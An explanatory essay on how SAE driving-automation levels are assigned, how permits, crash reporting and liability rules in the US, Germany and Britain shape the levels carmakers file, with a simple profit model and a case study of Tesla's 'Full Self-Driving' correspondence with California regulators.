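# How liability shapes the autonomy levels companies claim for their systems

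## The SAE driving levels and who assigns them

Driving automation is hardware and software that does some or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Companies that claim more automation in product names and advertisements make their cars more attractive to buyers. The same claim in filings to regulators and courts can bring permits, reporting duties and responsibility for crashes. For both audiences, the usual measure is a scale of six levels, 0 to 5, set out in standard J3016 by SAE International, an association of engineers.

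Tesla sells its best-known feature under a name that suggests a much higher SAE level than the one it reports to regulators. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was still offering American customers "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month. On the SAE scale, "full driving automation" is Level 5. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars over the feature, then called "Full Self-Driving Beta". In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, Tesla classed it as a Level 2 driver support feature, meaning that the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for the driving. Tesla had written much the same to California's regulators.

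The filing can still be a correct use of the scale, because the levels do not grade how well a car drives.

### Four questions

SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014 and published the latest revision, written with the International Organization for Standardization, in April 2021. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the committee largely adopted the levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had set out in a 2013 study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added a sixth level.

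The levels divide up the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, speeding up and slowing down, noticing and responding to other road users and hazards, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It doesn't include choosing a destination or departure time. Fallback means that when the system breaks down or leaves the conditions it can handle, a person or system must take over the driving or bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker designed the feature to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day.

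With those terms in hand, four questions settle a feature's level.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who handles fallback? | In what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
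| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it intervenes only momentarily. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to anything. SAE calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support", though most people call both driver assistance. From Level 3 upward, SAE uses the term "automated driving system" because the system performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is engaged.

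### One traffic jam, two levels

*Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, presented by Ford engineer Levasseur Tellis for a consortium of six carmakers, describes a scenario in which a feature is driving a car through stop-and-go motorway traffic. A truck ahead drops debris on the road, a situation outside the feature's operational design domain.

If the feature is Level 2, it steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but it doesn't have to recognise the debris or warn the driver about it. The driver should already be watching the road and is responsible for seeing the debris and braking or steering around it. If a sensor fails, the driver must take over immediately. According to Tellis, the maker has a duty to make the automation predictable and to avoid a design that encourages the driver to stop watching.

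A Level 3 version would drive on the same road at the same speed, perhaps with much of the same hardware, but the person behind the wheel may look away. The system has to detect whatever matters within its domain and recognise, while there is still time to act, that it is nearing a situation it cannot handle. It then issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, returns to the task. It issues the same request when the jam clears and the car is about to leave its domain. A Level 4 version would have to find a safe place to stop by itself if nobody responded.

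A Level 3 user still has some duties, such as responding to a blown tyre even if no alert sounds. But the user does not have to scan for debris that the system might have missed. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (Koopman, 2021) notes that people often get this point wrong.

So the human's role separates Level 2 from Level 3, though Level 3 also has technical requirements. A Level 3 system must be able to detect its own limits, and Tellis concedes in the slides that an interface able to bring back an inattentive driver still "requires invention". But SAE International sets only minimum capabilities for each level, so a system that could meet every Level 3 requirement is still Level 2 if its maker designs it for a human who watches the road throughout. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on automated vehicle safety for some three decades, writes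 in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a car could cross the United States without a single intervention and still be Level 2 if the manufacturer intended a human to be there in case one was needed.

A higher-level system is not necessarily harder to build. The driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks at airports for decades count as Level 4, but a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE accordingly treats the levels as categories, not as a ranking by merit or sophistication, and rules out fractions and qualifiers, so the widely used industry label "Level 2+" is not a valid level under J3016.

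### The maker decides

An SAE level applies to a feature, and one car can have features at several levels. The standard gives the example of a vehicle whose owner uses Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking in turn during one trip. Calling the whole vehicle "a Level 3 car" is therefore incorrect under SAE's definitions.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the user. SAE International acknowledges that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. Poor performance does not automatically change it. A Level 5 feature that encounters a road it cannot handle does not become Level 4, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user. These roles depend on both the system's design and the manufacturer's instructions,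 so the wording of an owner's manual partly determines the classification.

In two fatal crashes, one in Tesla's California case and the other in Uber's test of a robotaxi, a human sat at the wheel to watch the automation and intervene. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) reports that Tesla placed its feature at Level 2 and Uber placed its own at Level 4. Uber's classification was correct under J3016, which bases a test vehicle's level on the intended production version. A company may not call a future driverless system Level 2 merely because a test driver is supervising it for now. This rule is the standard's main guard against companies claiming too low a level, but applying it requires knowing what the company intends.

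Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen tried to make classification systematic for NHTSA and produced a flow chart much like the four questions above. But here too, Tellis, Engelman and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, correct classification requires the manufacturer to describe the feature's proper use. Their method begins with a form that the manufacturer fills in, and they acknowledge that it relies on self-reporting. They illustrated it with two invented carmakers, Acme and GloCo, because real designs varied too much and competition was too strong for the companies to share test data.

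The maker also chooses the operational design domain. According to a footnote in J3016, the domain's limits may reflect business considerations, including "revenue potential and risk management strategies", as well as technical capability. A company could therefore restrict a capable system to a narrow set of roads, or to a supervised role, for non-engineering reasons, and readers could not tell why from the published level.

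### A description that laws came to use

SAE says it wrote a vocabulary, and none of this would be a flaw in one. It describes the levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", and use of the standard is voluntary. A feature that doesn't meet the Level 4 definition is not Level 4, and SAE cautions against calling it "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for that reason. SAE also advises against the term "self-driving", which people apply to anything from an empty car to one that only steers, but the standard cannot stop a company from using the term in a product name.

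One of the same document's stated purposes, though, is to help settle questions of scope in laws and regulations, and legislators have used it that way. Koopman points out that many American states have laws that apply to vehicles at Levels 3, 4 and 5 but not Level 2. He calls this the "Level 2 loophole" because a company can avoid those laws by involving a person and declaring the system Level 2. A category based on the maker's intent works tolerably well among engineers who want to understand one another, but much less well when the maker stands to gain or lose from the classification.

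Koopman mostly objects to how people read and use the levels. His user guide to J3016 explains what the standard does and does not require and rebuts common myths about it. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2021) argues that the levels reflect an engineer's view of the system rather than that of the person in the driver's seat, and he would sort features by the user's responsibilities instead. In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2021) adds that consumers need something they can grasp from a single picture, which he does not think J3016 can supply.

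Koopman also objects to treating the numbers as a ladder that a company climbs, or as a sign of safety. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he says the levels were never meant as a path to deployment, though the numbering suggests one. J3016 does not require a Level 2 car to monitor whether its driver is paying attention, although people supervise automation badly and do worse as it improves. It also allows a Level 2 feature to engage on roads it was never meant for, whereas Level 3 and 4 features must refuse. In 2022, Koopman argued that no government should write the levels into its safety regulations.

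SAE can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Before J3016, NHTSA and the German institute each had their own scale, and when the carmakers' consortium compared the three, it found SAE's the best fit for its purposes. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a retrospective from SAE, credits the standard with giving the field common terms and says it came to recognise the human roles in automation over time. The 2021 revision sharpened the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). SAE's consumer chart, reprinted in SAE Update (2022), starts from what the human has to do. At Levels 0 to 2 it reads "You are driving", even with feet off the pedals. This answers part of the complaint about perspective but not the objection about regulation,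 because a clearer chart still leaves the choice of level with the company.

### What a court would ask

The SAE level does not settle who pays for a crash. J3016 warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may mean something different in law, and American courts have mostly relied on older legal doctrines. According to *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, a commentary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, liability may continue to be argued case by case under familiar product-liability principles until legislators write clearer rules. The details vary by state, but five ideas recur. To illustrate them, suppose the Level 2 traffic-jam feature runs into the debris and people are hurt.

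Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who was reading messages was probably negligent. The company can be negligent too, for instance if it released the feature after finding in its own tests that drivers stopped watching the road.

A product defect claim depends more on the product than on anyone's conduct. A car may have a manufacturing defect, such as a badly fitted camera, or a design defect shared by every car of that design. In design cases, courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, or whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Advertising is relevant to the second test because a product's name helps shape what buyers expect.

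Failure-to-warn claims cover products that needed better instructions or clearer notice of their dangers. An instruction in the manual for drivers to pay constant attention helps the company, but a court may still find a warning inadequate if it was hard to notice or if the company's marketing contradicted it.

A company can be liable for negligence or a defective design even if it made no promise about its product. Liability for misrepresentation requires a false statement about something important, which another person reasonably relies on and is harmed by. Tesla has spoken as though all liability were of this second kind. After a driver, Walter Huang, died in a Model X in 2018, the company said that "the fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise" (quoted in *Unsafe At Any Level*, Communications of the ACM), and added that it had made no such promise about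 Autopilot.

Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility by percentage. A filed level can help a company most here, because "Level 2" supports the argument that watching the road was the driver's job. Suppose an injured driver has $1 million in losses, and the jury puts 60 percent of the blame on the driver and 40 percent on the manufacturer. The driver would collect $400,000 in some states, but nothing in states that bar recovery by anyone more than half at fault.

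## What a higher level costs a company and what it earns

A "Level 2" filing can help a company after a crash, when a jury divides the blame. Even before a crash, the filed level determines whether the company needs a permit, how many crashes it must report and, in some countries, who is responsible for a traffic offence. Most of these duties start at Level 3. They are separate from liability for injuries, and a company might file a lower level to avoid either the duties or the liability.

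### California's permits

In California a company needs one permit to test an autonomous vehicle on public roads and another to put it into general use. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote the rules for both in April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers vehicles that can operate at Level 3, 4 or 5, or that the maker designed to do so. A car with only Level 2 features needs neither permit.

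A testing permit costs only $3,600 and covers up to ten cars and twenty test drivers. The company must show that it could pay $5 million in court judgments. It must also describe its safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It may not charge the public for rides while testing.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker of an ordinary passenger car to drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode across the operational design domain before the car is approved for general use. Two test cars covering 500 miles a week each would take about a year, which is manageable for a carmaker. The promises that go with the application may worry its lawyers more. The company must certify that the car cannot engage the system outside its domain, that the system is designed to obey traffic law, and that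 a recorder will keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision. It must also submit a year's record of system failures and hard-braking events, and tell buyers that they can use the feature only while the company holds its permit. A suspension would therefore take away something customers had already paid for.

The duties continue once the cars are on sale. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists new powers to restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police officers who see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law have been able since July 2026 to send the manufacturer a notice that it must answer within 72 hours. At Level 2, the officer would ticket the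 driver instead.

California has also taken away some of the maker's freedom to choose its own level. The California DMV may use any relevant information to decide whether a car counts as autonomous. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency added examples to clarify this, including manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other agencies, and media sources. A company's own publicity could therefore undermine its filing. The rules' use of the word "capable" also matters, because J3016 instead goes by what the maker intended. But the rules are only months old, and it is not yet clear how hard the DMV will press a company that insists a human must supervise its very capable system.

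### Federal crash reports

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not to hold a permit of this kind. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies if a Level 2 feature or an automated driving system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before a crash and the end of the crash. The order took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It takes its definitions and its treatment of prototypes from J3016, and it does not cover Level 1 features.

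| What happened in the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
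| Lesser property damage, where the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

The 2025 amendment relaxed the order for all companies by giving them five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also dropped tow-away crashes from the Level 2 reporting list but kept them for Levels 3 to 5, which widened the difference between the two. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) justifies the difference on the grounds that automated driving systems control more of the driving and so warrant closer oversight.

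The paperwork costs little. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year at two hours each, or roughly $2.4 million in labour for the whole industry. By its figures, a company reporting on automated driving systems spends about 166 hours a year, or $21,000. A company reporting on Level 2 features spends about 188 hours, or $24,000, presumably because many more Level 2 cars are on the road. A large Level 2 maker would file more reports if it moved up a level, but even 3,000 extra reports would cost only about $760,000.

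If reporting gives companies a reason to claim a lower level, it is probably because of what the reports reveal. NHTSA publishes them and uses them to look for defects, which can lead to investigations and recalls. Companies may ask it to withhold the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. An outsider would want that last item to judge whether a company had described its system fairly. Failing to report truthfully can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

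Companies do not always report the wrong level for strategic reasons. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies reported some Level 2 features as automated driving systems and some automated driving systems as Level 2. A company trying to minimise its duties would make only the second mistake.

The difference between the levels may grow. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported in 2025 that NHTSA planned to make its crash reporting order permanent, though in May 2026 the agency was still keeping the order in force in its existing form. OMB, the White House budget office, lists another planned NHTSA rule on how to assess the safety of automated driving systems, probably with repeatable tests. Those tests would not apply to Level 2 features. Texas now has its own authorisation law.

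### Germany and Britain

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow "highly" and "fully" automated driving, which correspond roughly to Level 3. The person at the wheel, who is still the driver under the Act, may turn away from the road while the function is engaged. The driver must stay alert enough to notice a request to take over, or an obvious sign that the function is no longer suitable, and must then take over without delay. The manufacturer's description of the system must include a binding declaration that the car meets the Act's technical requirements.

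Victims claim compensation in much the same way at every level. They can claim from the car's keeper, usually the owner, without proving that anyone was at fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault, which should be easier if the law allowed them to look away. For automated driving, the Act raises the cap on the keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries in one crash from €5 million to €10 million. The manufacturer usually becomes involved later, if the insurer tries to recover what it paid, and the insurer must then prove a defect or some other breach of duty.

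Germany, the main market for the first Level 3 cars, has no general rule that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, so analysts at S&P Global overstate the law when they write that it is. Some makers have accepted responsibility voluntarily. *SAE J3016* (MacRae and Khan, 2023), a discussion among analysts at the same firm, mentions public promises by Volvo and Mercedes-Benz, though Mercedes-Benz excluded crashes in which the driver had failed in a duty of care. Khan asks what that duty consists of when the driver is allowed to look away.

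Germany requires more of a company at Level 4. Under a 2021 amendment, a Level 4 service needs a federal operating permit, an approved operating area, and a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the car remotely.

A higher level can also shrink a system's market. S&P Global notes that United Nations rules cover Level 3 lane-keeping systems and advanced Level 2 assistance separately. Countries have to fit the Level 3 rule into their traffic law before anyone can use such a system there, and only a few have, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. Level 2 approvals face fewer legal obstacles because the driver stays responsible.

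Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether a car is self-driving, and it may authorise only a car that can drive safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is then responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously while the feature is engaged. The user-in-charge must still respond to a request to take over and keeps duties such as insuring the car. The company can face fines or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information it must disclose.

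A separate statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. The insurer pays the victim first and can then pursue whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. So even in Britain, the change in criminal responsibility is clearer than the change in who finally pays. A company that never applies for authorisation avoids all the new duties and leaves its customers responsible as drivers, though the 2024 Act makes it an offence for such a company to market its car as self-driving. The government planned to bring the Act's main provisions into force in the second half of 2027.

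### How much of the crash bill moves

American law mostly leaves this to the courts. A company that claims Level 2 can still have to pay part of the costs of a crash. Villasenor (2014), in *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, gives an example using NHTSA's older scale, on which Level 2 also left the driver responsible for monitoring the road. A driver takes over too late and crashes. The injured person argues that the car should have warned the driver earlier. The maker replies that the warning was adequate and that a slightly earlier one would have needed very expensive sensors. The company could lose such a design-defect case even if everybody agreed the driver was supposed to be watching.

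Even at higher levels, manufacturers don't bear all the liability. Wyatt (2019), in *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles*, gives several reasons. In many states a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care and met the state of the art. Other people may be at fault, such as a pedestrian who steps out of the shadows just before the car arrives. Suppliers of sensors, maps and software may have to pay part of the damages. Early lawsuits over Tesla's Level 2 system also named other defendants. One driver sued the owner of a car abandoned on the highway, and another sued the service centre that had replaced a sensor.

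Wyatt, a partner at the law firm Skadden, also groups Levels 2 and 3 together as systems that rely on the driver's continued attention. J3016 does not group them this way, but a judge or jury easily could, and the maker's share of liability would then be only slightly higher at Level 3 than at Level 2.

Too few Level 3 cars have been on the road for court judgments to show how large the rise is. That uncertainty may itself put companies off. In the discussion with MacRae and Khan, their colleague Jeremy Carlson said that many carmakers had Level 3 systems they could deploy at up to 130 km/h, and that some were holding them back because regulators had not clarified liability. He was summarising private conversations with companies, which may prefer blaming regulators to admitting that a product isn't ready.

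### A model of the choice

Suppose a company has one driving system and two decisions to make. It can give the system a bold name that suggests the car drives itself, or a plain one. It can file the system as Level 2 or as Level 3. Its profit from these two decisions is:

**Profit = R + U − D − (q × H) − (p × S)**

- R is the extra sales that come from the public claim.
- U is revenue that only the filed level unlocks, such as fares from cars with nobody at the wheel.
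- D is the cost of permits and reporting.
- H is the total cost of crashes, and q is the share of it that the company pays.
- S is the penalty for a gap between the claim and the filing, and p is the chance of having to pay it.

The following figures are invented and in millions of dollars. A bold name brings in 40, and a plain name brings in nothing. Crashes cost 60 in total, of which the company pays 20 percent at Level 2 and 90 percent at Level 3. Permits and reporting cost 15 at Level 3 and nothing at Level 2. A company that combines a bold name with a Level 2 filing has a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 100. For now, U is zero.

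| Name and filed level | Extra sales (R) | Permits and reports (D) | Crash costs (q × H) | Expected penalty (p × S) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, Level 2 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 10 | **18** |
| Bold, Level 3 | 40 | 15 | 54 | 0 | **−29** |
| Plain, Level 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | **−12** |
| Plain, Level 3 | 0 | 15 | 54 | 0 | **−69** |

The table omits the ordinary profit on the car, which is the same in every row, so a negative number doesn't mean the company loses money on each sale. The company does best by far when it gives the product a bold name and files it at a low level. Moving that product up to Level 3 would add 42 in crash costs and 15 in permit and reporting costs but save the expected penalty of 10, leaving the company 47 worse off.

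Liability is the larger cost here, but the company would file low even if its liability didn't rise. If its share of crash costs stayed at 20 percent at Level 3, the bold name would earn 13 there, still less than the 18 it earns with a low filing. If permits and reports were free and only liability rose, the bold name would earn −14 at Level 3. With both costs removed, it would earn 28, and the company would file high. Since either cost alone is enough to make the company file low, observers can't tell from a bold name and a low filing whether it is avoiding liability or the cost of permits and reports.

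#### Raising the penalty

A regulator might respond by punishing the gap between name and filed level more often. With a penalty of 100, the bold name becomes unprofitable once the chance of punishment passes 40 percent, because the expected penalty then exceeds the 40 in extra sales. The company switches to a plain name but still files Level 2, since −12 is better than −29. Buyers get a more accurate name, but the company keeps its light reporting and small share of crash costs.

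Only the product of p and S matters in this model, so a regulator that catches one company in ten would need a penalty above 400 to have the same effect.

Tougher penalties can lead a company to file at a higher level if the name is valuable enough. Suppose the bold name brought in 70 instead of 40. Using it and filing at Level 3 would earn 1, more than using the plain name at Level 2. Filing at Level 3 adds 42 in crash costs and 15 for permits and reports, so once the expected penalty passed 57, the company would keep the bold name and file at Level 3.

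#### Giving the company a reason to file high

The other way to change the filing is to make the higher level worth something. With the original figures, a company that already uses the bold name will file Level 3 when:

**U + (p × S) > D + (the rise in q × H)**

The right-hand side is 57 and the expected penalty is 10, so U has to exceed 47. If U is 100, the company earns 71 with the bold name at Level 3 and voluntarily files at the higher level.

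Robotaxi companies are in this position because they want to run cars without drivers and collect fares, which they cannot do at Level 2. A company selling cars to private owners gets much less from the higher level. According to S&P Global, the first Level 3 options in Germany cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved motorways. If the invented figures were in euros, about 7,200 buyers paying €6,500 would bring in about €47 million, and the company would still have to pay for the lidar, radar and computers.

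S&P Global attributes carmakers' caution about Level 3 to weak demand and high costs as well as liability. The model cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, because weak demand means a small U, which leads to the same low filing as a large jump in q. Separating them would require cases where one changed and the others did not, such as a country that shifted liability without changing its permit rules.

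### What the model leaves out

The model treats a false Level 2 filing and a real decision to design for a supervising driver as the same choice. They are very different to a regulator, because only the false filing breaks a reporting rule. The supervised design is also less useful to a buyer.

The model also leaves out the quality of the system. A better system would crash less, reducing H and the liability cost of moving up. But with these figures, a company would still file at Level 2 even if its system never crashed. With the bold name, it would earn 30 at Level 2 and 25 at Level 3, because permits and reports cost more than the expected penalty. A buyer therefore couldn't judge the system's quality from the low filing.

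The comparison should also include better sensors and more testing, which could easily cost more than the permits. It should include reputation as well, since a scandal over a misleading name might hurt sales of every car the company makes, and a Level 3 approval might impress buyers who never order the option. The model also leaves out companies that wait for the law to settle, as some of Carlson's carmakers said they were doing.

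Perhaps the most serious omission is the effect the name may have on how people drive. H is 60 in every row, but a driver who believes a bold name may watch the road less, and more people may be hurt. At Level 2 the company pays only a fifth of crash costs, so with the other figures unchanged, those costs could rise from 60 to 210 before the company preferred the plain name. The company would bear 30 of the extra 150, and drivers, victims and insurers would bear the other 120. In practice the company's share would probably rise too, since injured people could use the name as evidence against it.

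### How economists have modelled liability

Economists have instead mostly studied which liability rule would lead companies and road users to take the right amount of care. In *Car Accidents in the Age of Robots* (2021), De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues model a manufacturer that can invest in making fully autonomous cars safer, and people who may buy one partly to pass their liability on to the manufacturer. They find that strict liability, under which the injurer pays regardless of fault, works better than negligence when it applies to both human drivers and manufacturers, because it improves the incentive to invest and encourages people to buy the cars.

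Buyers value the transfer of liability, which the simple model above leaves out. If a Level 3 car relieved its owner of responsibility for crashes, some buyers would pay more for it, and the higher price would cover part of the company's higher crash costs. That weakens the case that liability alone keeps companies at Level 2. But the higher price depends on buyers understanding the transfer and on insurers lowering their premiums to match.

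In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that when autonomous vehicles dominate the roads, ordinary strict liability works poorly for collisions between them. Each side pays for the other's losses and is compensated for its own, so neither faces the full cost of the crash. He proposes that each side pay damages to the state instead. This would improve incentives at the top of the SAE scale, but if the payments began at Level 3, they would also raise q there and give companies another reason to file Level 2.

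Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, add human drivers who respond to the autonomous cars around them. As these cars spread, human drivers may take less care because they expect the cars to avoid them. This resembles the misplaced trust that the profit model leaves out, except that the careless person here is in a different car. In their model, a lawmaker can counter this effect with a well-chosen liability rule. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022), in *Smart Products*, let the manufacturer delay its launch as well as choose how much to spend on safety.

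*Liability for Robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2022) proposes that operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and that manufacturers pay for the rest. In the paper's analysis, this gives operators and victims a reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to invest in safety. But this is also the rule that a company could exploit most easily with a label, because whether an operator was negligent depends on what the operator was supposed to be doing. If a manufacturer designs its feature for constant supervision, the driver can end up paying for an accident that the manufacturer would otherwise have paid for.

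All of these models take as given which vehicles are autonomous, so a company can't choose its product's legal category. Research on advertising comes closer to addressing what companies choose to claim. In *False Advertising*, Rhodes and Wilson (2018) study companies that can overstate their quality to buyers who know that some claims are false, and a policymaker who can fine those companies. They find that under some conditions the best policy tolerates some false advertising. But the companies in their model make a single claim to a single audience, and can't describe the same product more modestly to a regulator.

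## What Tesla told buyers and what it told regulators

In the profit model, a company did best by giving its system a bold name and filing it as Level 2. Tesla has done both for years. Outsiders can read much of what it told officials because California's public-records law covers companies' letters to state agencies. Tesla sent the most revealing letters to the California DMV, which issues permits for autonomous vehicles and also licenses the businesses that make and sell cars. The DMV accepted Tesla's description of its system as Level 2, but it could still punish the company for describing the system more boldly to buyers.

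### The letters about City Streets

In October 2020 Tesla released its "full self-driving beta" to a few dozen owners, according to a March 2021 article in Ars Technica. In letters to the DMV, Tesla used a plainer name, City Streets, for the main new feature, which could stop at junctions, drive through them and make turns. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that the DMV had been asking about the technology since late 2019 and reminding Tesla that it had no permit to deploy autonomous vehicles. PlainSite, a website that publishes legal documents, made the correspondence public in March 2021.

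On 20 November 2020 Tesla told the DMV that City Streets kept the car firmly at Level 2. It listed what the software could not recognise or respond to: stationary objects and debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, large junctions without signals, anything hidden from view, bad weather, awkward or aggressive vehicles in the car's path, and unmapped roads. Muscle Cars & Trucks' *Surprise Tesla admits full self driving beta is not full self driving* quotes another passage, in which Tesla said that drivers would have to step in without an alert in some situations. This is ordinary for a Level 2 system, though alarming for one called "full self-driving".

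Miguel Acosta, who ran the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, then asked which of these limits would remain when Tesla released the feature to everyone. EV Pulse's *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" City Streets function* prints the exchange. The answer mattered because J3016 classifies a prototype by the intended production version. The Level 2 filing was therefore right if Tesla meant the finished feature to have a human supervisor. If City Streets was an early version of a car that would drive itself, Tesla had filed it at the wrong level and probably needed a testing permit.

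Eric Williams, Tesla's associate general counsel, answered in December that the company expected the feature "to remain largely unchanged" in a full release. He did not foresee improvements that would make the system responsible for the whole dynamic driving task, so the final version would still be Level 2. "True autonomous features" (Level 3 and above) would go through their own development, validation and early release. Tesla would not release those to the general public until it had validated them and obtained any required permits.

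In another December letter, Tesla wrote that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system", according to The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"*. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report each year how often the automation disengaged. Tesla reported no disengagements for 2020, saying it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on the state's public roads.

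Some critics took the December letter as a confession. Ed Niedermeyer, a prominent Tesla sceptic, said it meant that "Full Self-Driving" would never drive itself. Ars Technica thought this was not quite fair, given what Williams wrote about later features. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* argued that there was no contradiction, because City Streets was one feature in the package customers had bought, and Tesla could add a Level 5 feature in a later update once regulators approved it.

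Electrek's reading fits the letter, but it is harder to reconcile with what Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in April 2019. Musk described one system that would first have every feature it needed, then become good enough that the person in the car could stop paying attention, and finally become reliable enough to persuade regulators. His account makes the beta an early stage of the driverless car, so J3016's prototype rule would point to a higher level. Williams instead described the driverless features as a later project. Tesla may not have decided which account was true, but the SAE level depends on it.

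### Musk's forecasts and the March 2021 call

Tesla was charging $10,000 for the package by early 2021. While Williams was writing to the DMV, Musk was predicting when Teslas would be able to drive themselves. According to Ars Technica, he predicted in 2019 that they would be capable of fully driverless operation by the end of 2020, and in December 2020 he moved the date to the end of 2021. *Tesla informs regulator that level 5 autonomous driving unachievable by year end* reports another forecast, from a January 2021 earnings call.

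| When | To buyers and investors | Between Tesla and the DMV |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2020 | Tesla releases a "full self-driving beta" to some owners | Tesla: City Streets is Level 2 and cannot recognise debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones |
| December 2020 | Musk is "extremely confident" of Level 5 by the end of 2021 | Tesla: the final release of City Streets will still be Level 2 |
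| January–March 2021 | Musk is "highly confident" that the car will drive itself more reliably than a human that year | Tesla: the cars are "firmly in L2", and it cannot say whether they will reach Level 5 by the end of the year |
| April–May 2021 | Tesla's website describes trips with "no action required" from the person in the driver's seat | DMV: Tesla has said it will seek permits before operating any feature at Level 3 or above |

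The March statements come from a call between DMV staff and four Tesla employees, and Acosta's notes on it are included in California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021). The DMV asked CJ Moore, a Tesla engineer, about Musk's talk of reaching Level 5 by the end of the year, and Acosta wrote that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality per CJ". The phrase became famous as Moore's, but it is Acosta's summary of what Moore said. Tesla said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement.

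According to the notes, Tesla also said that the system could not move to a higher level until drivers needed to intervene only about once every one or two million miles. Drivers in the pilot had covered just over 153,000 miles combined. Even with no interventions, that would have been far too few miles to show that the system met the target.

The DMV also wanted to know how Tesla would explain the feature's limits to people. Until then, Tesla had telephoned participants individually. The pilot had 824 cars, all but 71 of them driven by employees. Tesla was about to expand it to around 1,600 participants and was making a video to explain the feature to them. It said that its sales staff took a training course and quizzes. These were real precautions, but they worked best for a small group made up mostly of employees, while a product's name and a chief executive's tweets reach everyone.

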